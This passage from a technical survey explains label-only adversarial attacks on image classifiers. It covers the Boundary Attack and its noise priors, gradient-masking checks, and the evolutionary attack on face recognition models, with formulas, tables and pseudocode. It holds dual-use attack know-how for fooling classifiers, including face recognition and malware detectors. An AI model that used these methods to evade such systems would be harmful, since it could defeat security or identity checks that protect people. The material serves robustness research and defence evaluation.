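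Against defences that used randomness, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on masking gradients, and partly defeated the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation size.

An attacker with full access can get around a masked gradient in two ways. They can repair the gradient, which requires some understanding of the defence but then gives a fast attack, or they can ignore it and use the model's predicted labels, which requires no such understanding but needs a great many queries.

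### Label-only attacks as a test for masking

The Boundary Attack has probably been most useful to researchers checking defences. Its slowness matters less to them because the queries take only computing time. The best gradient-based attack should do at least as well as one that uses only labels. If the label-only attack does better, the gradient-based one has failed, probably because the defence masks the model's gradients.

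Thermometer encoding would have raised the alarm in this way. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against the designers' gradient-based attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The others are:

- a single gradient step works better than many;
- an attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images;
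- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger allowed perturbation doesn't lead to more successes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned this experience into a checklist, which advises researchers to try "at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack" and names the Boundary Attack among the candidates. It notes that masking can also make score-based attacks fail, for example when a model cuts its outputs off at a threshold, while label-only attacks are harder to obstruct by accident. It also recommends comparing attacks image by image, because an attack that is weaker on average may still do better on some images.

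The checklist comes with a warning that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient, and later work supports this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences. The designers of nearly all of them had tested them with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the image can switch many units on or off and make the predictions jump. For defences whose loss is hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues suggest score-based or label-only attacks. But no single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

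Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can also show none of the five warning signs and still owe its apparent robustness to gradient masking. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network.

### What a failed attack proves

When a label-only attack fails, the network may be robust, or the walk may have stopped at a local minimum, stalled or run out of queries.

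The most common problem in recent evaluations is that the attack runs out of queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests its defence with HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of random samples. With at most 3,000 queries per file, the attack succeeded on 18.7% of files. A gradient-based attack using BPDA succeeded on 31.5% with an average of 38 queries. The paper concludes that the defence's robustness is not due to masking.

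The gradient-based attack beat the label-only attack, as one would expect if the model doesn't mask its gradients. But a label-only attack that stops early would also lose on a masked model, as long as the gradient-based attack worked at all. If the success rate keeps rising when a researcher doubles the number of queries, the label-only attack hadn't finished.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which evaluates cybersecurity classifiers, runs HopSkipJump for eight rounds with 20 samples each, or 160 queries per input plus the binary searches that locate the boundary. Security data usually have far fewer features than photographs have pixels, which makes a small query budget more effective, but 20 samples still give only a rough estimate of the gradient direction.

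Sometimes the attack may not have been implemented correctly. *INSIGHT* (2025), which presents a system for detecting and explaining AI-generated images, reports that the Boundary Attack had little effect on the system's explanations and infers that the system doesn't depend on gradient masking. Its formula for the attack has no random sideways step and no test of the label. The formula moves the image in a straight line towards the initial adversarial example, whereas the real attack moves away from that example and towards the original image. The paper also describes the perturbations as sparse, although the Boundary Attack spreads noise over nearly every pixel. If the code matched the formula, the result provides no evidence about masking.

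*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents audit models for security problems. It includes a simplified Boundary Attack that counts the steps it takes to reach the boundary from each of 50 test points, rather than measuring the size of the perturbation. The count depends on the step size as well as the distance, so it is comparable only between models tested with identical settings.

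The more careful evaluations investigate when an attack fails. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballot papers, using several gradient-based attacks with no limit on how much they could change each pixel. Accuracy should have dropped to zero, but one attack left a network with 16%. The researchers attributed this to masking and then changed the loss that their best attack used. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests for masking would have shown that the defence's original evaluation was unreliable.

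*Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. One held up well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks, which is the pattern gradient masking produces. Against another, which rebuilds images more realistically, attacks with the true gradients were the strongest or nearly so. But at the largest perturbations, gradients from a substitute sometimes worked better, so this defence may also mask its gradients to some extent.

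## How does prior knowledge speed up the walk?

A researcher checking a defence can let the Boundary Attack run for a million queries, but an attacker who pays for each query usually can't. Most of the queries test useless sideways moves, because the attack is equally likely to move in any sideways direction. Brunner and colleagues (ICCV 2019) pointed out that the attack doesn't need to sample these directions uniformly. It checks every proposal with the model before accepting it, so a badly chosen distribution of proposals wastes queries but never produces a false success. They therefore treat the attack as a sampling method that an attacker can bias with a prior, which is a belief about which directions are promising.

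The calculation for a flat boundary shows what a prior has to achieve. The speed of the unbiased walk is proportional to $1/N$. Suppose the attacker instead gives the noise in pixel value $i$ its own variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $g_i$ be the components of the most useful sideways direction, a vector of length 1. The factor $1/N$ then becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \, g_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

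This is a weighted average of the squares $g_i^2$. With equal variances it equals $1/N$, and it is larger only if the attacker puts more noise where $g_i^2$ is large. The same formula applies if $i$ indexes the image's cosine waves instead of its pixels. A label-only attacker doesn't know $g$, so every prior is a guess about $g$.

### Three biases for the sideways step

The first bias of Brunner and colleagues favours low-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes gradually across the image. Independent noise in every pixel looks like television static and contains mostly high frequencies. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar colours, and many defences of the time smoothed or denoised the image, which removes static but leaves low-frequency patterns. The attack generates these patterns with Perlin noise, a computer graphics method that creates natural-looking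 textures by blending smoothly between random values on a coarse grid. It reshuffles a list of 256 numbers to produce a new pattern for each proposal.

The second bias is a mask that concentrates the change where the current image and the original still differ:

$$M = |x_{adv} - x_{orig}|, \qquad \eta_{biased} = \frac{M \odot \eta}{\|M \odot \eta\|}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying the two lists value by value, and the division restores the length. A pixel value that differs by 0.4 therefore gets ten times as much noise as one that differs by 0.04. For example, if a targeted attack starts from a photograph with a similar background, the mask adds little noise to the background, where noise would only create differences that the walk has to remove later. The attack recomputes the mask at every step.

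The third bias comes from a surrogate model, and the attack applies it in three stages.

1. It moves a short way from the current image towards the original, to a point that is no longer adversarial, and computes the surrogate's gradient there.
2. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the line to the original, which leaves a purely sideways direction $\eta_{PG}$.
3. It mixes this direction with the random draw $\eta$, after scaling both to the same length:

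$$\eta_{biased} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

The weight $w$ controls how much the sideways step follows the surrogate's gradient instead of a random direction. At $w = 1$ the step has no randomness and amounts to one iteration of an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

### Why a poor surrogate is still useful

A pure transfer attack fails when the surrogate's decision boundary differs too much from the target's, and more queries don't help. Brunner and colleagues ran such an attack, using PGD on the surrogate, on the same images they used to test their own attack. It succeeded on 7% of them within 500 queries, 9% within 5,000, and still 9% within 15,000.

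In the biased walk, the surrogate only influences the proposals. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and the surrogate's gradient gives no help because it is perpendicular to the useful direction. Half of the squared length of each sideways move is then wasted, so on a flat boundary the attack needs about twice as many proposals.

Even a slightly informative gradient is better than a random direction. For a 299 × 299 colour image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the useful direction. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.01 is still 89.4 degrees away from the useful direction, but it contributes about five times as much as a random direction.

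By the same arithmetic, if the cosine were −0.01, nearly every proposal would fail until the attacker reduced $w$. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading gradient with a high weight would reduce efficiency. In one of their examples, a photograph of a cello, the surrogate bias on its own seemed to make the result worse. An attacker who notices this can set $w$ to zero and continue with the other biases, which isn't possible in a pure transfer attack.

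### The test on ImageNet

Brunner and colleagues tested every combination of the three biases against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each photograph had a randomly chosen target label, and each attack had 15,000 queries. An attack succeeded if it came within an L2 distance of 25.89 of the original. The surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2, an ordinary pretrained network that they chose because it transfers poorly.

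| Active biases | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 6% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Mask and surrogate | 6% | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| Perlin | 8% | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Perlin and surrogate | 8% | 32% | 50% | 60% |
| Perlin and mask | 9% | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 69% | 85% |

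Perlin noise is the most effective single bias. Combined with the mask, it gains 47 percentage points at 15,000 queries, more than the sum of their separate gains of 24 and 11. One bias concerns the texture of the noise and the other its location. If they are largely independent, each should multiply the speed of the walk, which would explain the larger combined gain.

The surrogate added little. With all three biases, the attack's success rate was three points lower at 10,000 queries and five points higher at 15,000 than with Perlin noise and the mask alone. The median number of queries until success was almost the same, 5,432 against 5,485. A success rate measured on 1,000 images varies by about 1.5 points by chance, so neither difference is strong evidence of a real effect. Brunner and colleagues attribute the small effect to the weakness of their surrogate.

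Two other label-only attacks did much worse on the same images. One turns the search into a smooth optimisation problem and reached 7%. The other estimates gradients from labels, and none of its runs succeeded before 276,000 queries. Brunner and colleagues ran both with the published code and recommended settings but chose new step sizes for the Boundary Attack, so the comparison may favour their own method.

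The simpler step-size rule also works better with a prior. The unbiased attack often failed 50 times in a row, which resets the step sizes, but with Perlin noise this happened very rarely.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The biased attack also did well against other teams' defences in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where more than 60 teams submitted attacks or robust models. The organisers ran each attack against the five best models at the time, using 64 × 64 pixel images from 200 classes. An attack had 1,000 queries per image, and its score was the median L2 distance over 200 images and the five models.

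Brunner and colleagues began with a crude attack that they meant as a dummy entry. It makes random guesses at a fixed distance from the original and uses binary search to shorten the distance whenever a guess fools the model. Switching from ordinary noise to Perlin noise reduced its median distance in the untargeted contest from 11.15 to 4.28, which was enough for a place in the top ten.

For the targeted contest, they used the Boundary Attack.

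| Bias | Median L2 distance | Typical change per pixel value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 46 |
| Perlin | 15.1 | 35 |
| Perlin and surrogate | 9.5 | 22 |

(The conversion to grey levels assumes pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which fits their remark that the starting image was still clearly visible after 1,000 unbiased steps.)

The last version took second place. Its surrogate shortened the distance by 37%, probably because it was better suited to the task. It combined two baseline networks supplied by the organisers, one of them adversarially trained, and most of the leading defences used related training. Brunner and colleagues say that most of the other winning attacks used much larger collections of surrogates. Brunner's team had no time to add the mask. A change of 22 grey levels is easy to see, so the result shows what an attack can achieve against hardened models with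 1,000 queries, not that invisible changes fool them.

### Cosine waves and the cost of a narrow band

At about the same time, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, biased the walk with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG files use to store pictures. The DCT writes each colour channel of a $d \times d$ image as a sum of $d^2$ cosine patterns, from broad to fine. To draw a proposal, the attacker gives random strengths to the broadest $rd \times rd$ patterns, sets the others to zero and converts the result back into pixels. With $r = 1/8$ and a 224 × 224 image, this leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64.

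Guo and colleagues measured how much this restriction hinders an attack by running the gradient-based Carlini & Wagner attack on ResNet-50 within bands of different widths.

| Share of each frequency axis, $r$ | Dimensions | Average MSE | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 56% |

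These figures give a rough estimate of how good the prior is. If the boundary is flat and the band holds a share $f$ of the squared length of the shortest route to it, the smallest MSE inside the band is $1/f$ times the unrestricted minimum. For $r = 1/8$, this gives an $f$ of about 0.4, although the band has only 1.6% of the dimensions. If the band holds a similar share of the useful sideways direction, the walk should be about 26 times faster.

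The measured gain was smaller. Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs until the MSE fell to 0.001, or about eight grey levels per pixel value. The median number of queries was 1,128 with low-frequency noise and 4,020 without it. Reaching a tighter target, an average L2 distance of 6.98, took an average of 2,926 queries with low-frequency noise and 14,217 without it. Both targets are much looser than a converged result, so the runs ended in the early phase, where the flat-boundary formula is least reliable. Part of the gain is also unrelated to frequency, because Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the sideways step at $\delta = 0.2$ and so needed one query per proposal instead of two.

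Low-frequency noise also defeats defences that clean up the image before classifying it. Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression and reducing each pixel value to 3 bits. The plain Boundary Attack made no progress against either, presumably because both remove the fine-grained noise that would otherwise change the label. The low-frequency version brought the average MSE down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without using any knowledge of the defence.

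The benefit of restricting the search to 2,352 dimensions seems to depend on those dimensions being low frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested gradient-based attacks that kept only the low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies of a perturbation. As Guo and colleagues summarise the result, having fewer dimensions isn't enough, because perturbing only the high frequencies doesn't provide the benefit. This agrees with the flat-boundary formula, in which a randomly chosen subspace leaves the speed unchanged.

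The advantage shrinks as the walk approaches the original image. Inside the $r = 1/8$ band, the closest adversarial image is about 1.6 times as far away as the closest one overall, so an attacker with a very large number of queries should eventually return to searching the full space. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that the Boundary Attack did no better with Perlin noise than without it, probably because the test used many queries. The best band also varies by image, so Guo and colleagues start several runs with different values of $r$ for each image and stop the least successful half every 500 steps until one remains.

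Guo and colleagues proposed low-frequency sampling for the random walk, but other kinds of attack have since used it too. *QEBA* (2020) uses it to estimate gradients from labels. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which uses the model's scores, draws its noise from the lowest 6.25% of frequencies.

### Learning from the walk itself

A prior can also come from the attack's own progress. *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling* (Shi, Han and Tian, 2020) introduced CAB, an attack that makes the variance of the noise in each pixel value proportional to the square of the current perturbation there. The mask of Brunner and colleagues uses the same weighting, although the two papers justify it differently.

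They argue that a step brings the image closest to the original when it points exactly opposite to the current perturbation, so they choose the variances to give the noise, on average, the same relative size in each pixel value as that ideal step. But the signs are still random, so a draw almost never points in the ideal direction, and the inward step already moves that way without relying on chance. A better justification may be that pixels where the perturbation is still large after many rounds of shrinking are often the ones that affect the model's prediction.

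CAB adds four things to the weighting:

- It changes only the fifth of the pixel values with the largest perturbation.
- It starts from an adversarial example made on a surrogate, which is much closer to the original than random noise.
- It shrinks both step sizes by 1% after every success.
- It learns from failures. On a flat boundary, if a sideways move leads out of the adversarial region, the opposite move leads further in. CAB therefore averages the moves that have failed since the last success and centres the next draw on the opposite of that average.

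Shi and colleagues tested CAB on twelve pairs of ImageNet networks, in which the surrogate differed from the target, with a limit of 300 queries. Averaged over the pairs, the plain Boundary Attack reduced the median starting distance by about 9% and CAB reduced it by about 31%. On smaller images, they added the parts of CAB one by one. The weighting and the rest of the basic method cut the median distance from 0.496 to 0.314, and shrinking the steps and using the failed moves cut it further to 0.269.

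CAB loses its lead over the plain attack when the starting point is already very good. When Shi and colleagues built the starting point on the target network itself, the plain attack ended slightly closer to the original image than CAB on all four ImageNet networks. The remaining perturbation is tiny by then, and sampling every pixel equally seems to work better.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, use successes as well as failures. Their attack, AHA, leaves the variances equal and moves the centre $\mu$ of the distribution after every query:

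$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\mu \pm \gamma\,\eta$$

The sign is plus if the draw $\eta$ succeeded and minus if it failed. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the influence of a draw fades over the next hundred or so queries, which suits a boundary whose orientation changes slowly. On a flat boundary, with the best step sizes for the unbiased walk, the centre would settle about a third of a standard deviation towards the useful side, raising the share of accepted proposals from 12% to about 20%.

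AHA also adjusts its inward step by how much progress its queries make, not just by whether they succeed. Every 30 queries, it averages the ratio of actual to expected reduction in distance, counting failures as zero, and multiplies the inward step by $(\bar r + 0.8)^2$, where $\bar r$ is that average. The step therefore stays the same when $\bar r$ is 0.2. On ResNet-50, this rule shortened the final distance by about 7% compared with a standard rule that counts only successes, but the result is sensitive to the constant 0.8. Changing it to 0.9 made the distance 55% longer, and changing it to 0.6 more than tripled the distance.

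Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs with 20,000 queries each. On ResNet-50, the mean L2 distance was 6.2 for AHA and 13.2 for the biased Boundary Attack without a surrogate. The biased attack was ahead at first, but AHA overtook it after nearly 10,000 queries, once AHA had collected enough history. The paper claims that AHA's perturbations are at least 24.3% smaller. This is true in comparison with the evolutionary attack of Dong and colleagues, which learns variances from successful moves. On VGG-16, however, the closest competitor was SurFree, and AHA's advantage over it was about 9%.

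Much of AHA's strength comes from an older prior, which is to draw the noise on a coarse grid with one sixteenth of the dimensions and enlarge it to fit the image. Without the grid, the distance on ResNet-50 rose from 6.2 to 10.8. Replacing the grid with low-frequency cosine noise gave 6.5, but using both gave 16.2, worse than using neither. Perlin noise and the mask had reinforced each other because they restrict different things, but the grid and the cosine filter both remove fine detail and together probably left too small a space to search.

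### Clearing the noise patch by patch

Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, cut a picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another. They usually need stronger noise than older networks before they give a wrong label, so a walk that starts from noise has further to go. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, found that the noise in many patches has no effect on the label. The Boundary Attack shrinks the noise at about the same rate everywhere, so the most sensitive patch limits the reduction in all the others, and noise that has no effect stays almost to the end.

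Their method, PAR, removes the useless noise first and makes no random draws. It keeps two maps, one of the amount of noise in each patch and one of the patches where removal has failed. At each query, it deletes all the noise from the noisiest patch that hasn't failed. If the image is no longer adversarial, PAR restores the noise and marks the patch as failed. When there are no patches left to try, it halves the patch width and repeats the process, going from 56 pixels down to 7.

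PAR takes about 250 queries on ViT-S/16, a small transformer, and another attack can then continue from its result. With the same total number of queries, starting from PAR's result cut the Boundary Attack's median distance on that network from 21.5 to 11.1. On ResNet-101, an older type of network, the distance fell from 16.3 to 7.3, so the idea isn't specific to transformers.

Priors may not always help. In a targeted test on ImageNet in the same paper, the biased Boundary Attack without a surrogate ended at a median distance of 67.7, worse than the plain version's 52.6. Brunner and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that the 2021 comparison used the same starting step sizes for both attacks, which may not have suited the biased one.

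### Searching in an autoencoder's code

The most recent of these priors comes from an autoencoder trained on images. Its encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder $G$ rebuilds the image from the code. A small change to the code alters shapes and textures in the rebuilt image instead of adding random noise. The rebuilt image always differs slightly from the original, so an attack that submits it starts with an unwanted error.

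Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the error by adding only the difference between two rebuilt images to the untouched original $x$:

$$x' = x + G(z) - G(E(x))$$

The attack searches over the code $z$. If $z$ equals the original's code, the difference is zero and $x'$ is exactly the original. The search uses the method of CGBA rather than a random walk. CGBA estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of random samples, then looks for a closer boundary point along a semicircle.

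In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, the new method reached a mean L2 distance of 12.8, compared with 21.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 77.9 for CGBA working on pixels. This is about a 1.7-fold improvement over the best competing method, although Khine and colleagues describe a sixfold improvement on the state of the art, based on the comparison with CGBA. Their targeted attack sometimes also adjusts its starting code by following the gradient of a classification loss, which a label-only attacker could get only from a surrogate model.

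Their explanation for the gain is partly doubtful. They prove that differences between pairs of rebuilt images can fill a space with up to twice as many dimensions as the code, and conclude that the attack has a larger space to search. But $E(x)$ is fixed during any one attack, so the possible images are a shifted copy of what the decoder can produce, with no extra dimensions. The improvement more likely comes from removing the reconstruction error and from what the autoencoder learned about images in training.

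That knowledge also limits how close the attack can get. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, the latent search reached a mean distance of 11.0 after 1,000 queries, compared with 13.2 for pixel-based CGBA. After 10,000 queries, CGBA was closer, at 1.7 compared with 3.1 for the latent search.

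## How does the evolutionary attack learn where to search?

Most of the priors above come from image frequencies, a surrogate or an autoencoder, all outside the walk. The evolutionary attack that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019 starts with equal variances in all directions and adjusts them after every successful step. Its method comes from evolution strategies, a family of search algorithms decades older than neural network attacks.

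### Parents, offspring and the shape of the noise

An evolution strategy searches for the input that minimizes a function, using only the function's values. In each generation, it adds random noise to a current solution, the parent, to produce one or more new solutions, the offspring, and keeps the best of them as the next starting point. The simplest version, the (1+1) strategy, has one parent and one offspring and keeps the better one. Auger and Hansen (2013), in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*, trace it back to the 1960s. The Boundary Attack is close to a (1+1) strategy, with the current adversarial image as the parent and the proposal as the offspring.

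The noise usually comes from a Gaussian distribution with a covariance matrix $C$. Its diagonal entries set how much each coordinate varies, and the other entries set how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together. Points of equal probability density form an ellipsoid. If all the variances are equal and the other entries are zero, the ellipsoid is a sphere and the search favours no direction. Unequal variances stretch it along the coordinate axes, and non-zero entries off the diagonal tilt it. If a model's predicted label changes only when two neighbouring pixels brighten together, a tilted ellipsoid can favour that combination. An ellipsoid aligned with the axes can only add more noise to each pixel, so the two brighten together only by chance.

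The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns this covariance matrix, $C$, as it searches. In each generation, it draws several offspring, ranks them, and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). It then adds a little of $y\,y^{\mathsf{T}}$ to $C$ for a successful step $y$, which makes similar steps more likely in the next generation.

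The product $y\,y^{\mathsf{T}}$ is the same for $y$ and $-y$, so this update loses the direction's sign. CMA-ES makes up for that with an evolution path, a sum of past steps in which older steps count less. Steps in similar directions build up in the path, while steps in opposite directions cancel out.

### One round of the attack

Dong and colleagues write the attack as the minimisation of a single function of the candidate image $x'$:

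$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \|x' - x\|_2 + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x' \text{ is adversarial} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack starts from an adversarial image, as the Boundary Attack does. An image that isn't adversarial has an infinite value, however close it is to the original $x$. If the search began among such images, every candidate would have the same value, and the attack couldn't tell which were better.

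```
x' ← any adversarial image
C ← 1 for each of the m coordinates;  p ← 0
repeat until the queries run out:
    z ← Gaussian noise in m dimensions with variances σ²C
    pick k of the m coordinates, favouring those with large C
    set all other coordinates of z to 0
    n ← z enlarged to the size of the image
    s ← x' + n + μ(x − x')
    if s is adversarial and closer to x than x' is:
        x' ← s
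        update p and C
    adjust μ to the share of recent successes
```

For the 112 × 112 face images, the noise comes from the 45 × 45 colour grid mentioned earlier, so $m$ is 6,075. The attack keeps only a twentieth of these values, about 304, because other attacks had fooled networks by changing very few pixels, which suggests that most coordinates don't matter. A label-only attacker can't see which ones do, so the attack picks coordinates with probability proportional to their variances in $C$, which record where past successes moved the image.

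Bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to full size by giving each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. Each chosen value becomes a soft patch about five pixels wide, so the noise is smooth, much like the low-frequency noise of Brunner and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues.

The term $\mu(x - x')$ then pulls the candidate towards the original by a fraction $\mu$ of the distance. Without this pull, random noise almost never brings an image closer in so many dimensions (Theorem 1 in the paper). Only one of the two parts of the last test needs the model. The attacker can compute the distance without it and discard a candidate that isn't closer without using a query, although the published algorithm counts every round as one query.

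The paper sets $\sigma$, the noise in each coordinate, to 1% of the L2 distance. This can't be literally right, because the noise would be about 29% as long as the distance once the 304 values were enlarged. A candidate would then come closer only if $\mu$ exceeded about 4%, and a pull that strong would nearly always take it back across the decision boundary. A more plausible reading is that the total noise is about 1% as long as the distance. That would be close to the best length in the earlier flat-boundary calculation, which was 1.5% for 6,075 dimensions at an angle of 45 degrees.

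### How a success changes the noise

After each success, the attack updates its evolution path $p$ and then each variance $C_{ii}$:

$$p \leftarrow (1 - c_c)\,p + \sqrt{c_c(2 - c_c)}\,\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad C_{ii} \leftarrow (1 - c_{cov})\,C_{ii} + c_{cov}\,p_i^2$$

Dong and colleagues set $c_c = 0.01$ and $c_{cov} = 0.001$. If one coordinate moved by exactly $+\sigma$ in every successful step, its entry in the path would climb to about 14.1. The square of that is 199, so a single update would then raise a variance of 1 to about 1.2. If the coordinate instead alternated between $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, its entry would settle near 0.07, whose square is 0.005, and its variance would slowly shrink. The square root in the first formula scales the path so that independent random moves of average size $\sigma$ would leave the variance at about 1.

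The path and the variances update slowly. Hansen measures this with a time horizon, the number of most recent updates that supply about 63% of the weight in the current estimate. It is roughly one divided by the learning rate, which gives 100 successful proposals for the path and 1,000 for the variances. If one proposal in five succeeds, the variances need about 5,000 queries to move most of the way from their equal starting values to values learned from successful proposals.

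### Why only the diagonal?

A full covariance matrix for 6,075 coordinates has 36.9 million entries, 18.5 million of them distinct. Dong and colleagues reject it because storage and computation grow at least with the square of $m$, the number of coordinates. Storage isn't a serious obstacle at this size, since all the entries take about 150 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. A full matrix for noise over every value of a 224 × 224 colour image would take about 90 gigabytes.

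The number of queries is the greater obstacle. The standard learning rate for a full matrix is about $2/m^2$, so learning the matrix would take about 18 million successful steps, far more than any realistic attack could make. Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, proposed keeping only the diagonal. Sampling then needs no slow matrix factorisation, and the learning rate can be much higher because there are only $m$ numbers to learn.

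The drawback is that the search can no longer learn which coordinates should move together. Ros and Hansen found that the benefits outweighed this drawback beyond about 100 dimensions, even on a standard test function whose variables depend on each other. For images, enlarging a coarse grid partly compensates, because it makes neighbouring pixels move together without the attack having to learn to do so.

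### The one-fifth success rule

The pull $\mu$ needs constant adjustment, just as the Boundary Attack's step sizes do. Dong's team borrowed a rule from Ingo Rechenberg's early work on evolution strategies, which treats a success rate of one in five as the sign of a well-chosen step:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu \cdot \exp(P_{success} - 1/5)$$

Here $P_{success}$ is the fraction of several recent proposals that succeeded. The paper doesn't give the number of proposals counted or the starting value of $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.01 and the attack computes $P_{success}$ from the last 30 proposals.

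| Successes out of 30 | $P_{success}$ | Factor | New $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.0082 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.0122 |
| 30 | 1 | 2.23 | 0.0223 |

The rule can more than double $\mu$ in one update but never cuts it by more than 18%, so halving it takes four updates with no successes. This asymmetry suits the start of an untargeted attack, when the image lies deep inside the adversarial region and $\mu$ can grow quickly.

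Rechenberg's rule originally controlled the size of the random noise. Here it controls the pull, and the noise stays at a fixed share of the distance. A success rate of one in five is still a sensible target. In the flat-boundary calculation, which assumes purely sideways noise of the best length, the walk is fastest when 12% of proposals succeed and only about 15% slower when 20% do.

### What it shares with the Boundary Attack

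Both attacks minimise the same objective, start from an adversarial image, stay on the adversarial side of the decision boundary, and scale their steps to the remaining distance from the original image. They differ in how they build each proposal and how they use the label the model predicts for it.

| | Boundary Attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | every pixel value, equally | about 304 of 6,075 grid values, by learned variances |
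| After adding noise | projects back to the same distance | no projection |
| Size of the noise | δ adapts, aiming at about 50% successes or more | fixed share of the distance |
| Size of the inward move | ε adapts to its own success rate | μ adapts, aiming at 20% |
| Queries per proposal | one or two | one |
| What a success changes | step sizes | μ, the evolution path and the variances |

Combining the sideways and inward moves takes fewer queries than testing each separately, but if the combined move fails, the failure doesn't show which of the two was too large. The evolutionary attack avoids this problem by adapting the size of only one of them.

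The adaptive covariance does not account for most of the evolutionary attack's gain, although most later papers describe the method in those terms. For example, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) sums it up as "random sampling with adaptive covariance".

### Which parts matter?

Dong and colleagues switched the components on one at a time and measured the average MSE after 10,000 queries on three face recognition models. "Dodging" means the model no longer recognises the person, and "impersonation" means it mistakes them for a specific other person.

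| Covariance adaptation | Coordinate selection | SphereFace, dodging | SphereFace, impersonation | ArcFace, dodging | ArcFace, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| yes | no | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| yes | equal odds | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| yes | odds follow the variances | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

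The third model, CosFace, gave the same ranking. Covariance adaptation alone lowers the MSE by 4% to 10%, which shortens the distance by at most 5%. This small gain is unsurprising if the variances take thousands of queries to become informative. Coordinate selection helps more, and about half of its benefit on SphereFace remains when every coordinate is equally likely to be selected and the attack uses nothing it has learned.

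The researchers tested covariance adaptation without the smaller search space, and the other rows appear to leave it out too. The complete attack, with the 45 × 45 grid, reached an MSE of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ for dodging on SphereFace with the same number of queries. If so, the grid cut the MSE fivefold, from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, while the other two components together cut it by about a third. The typical change per pixel value falls from 4.1 grey levels with neither component to 3.3 with both, and to 1.5 when the grid is added.

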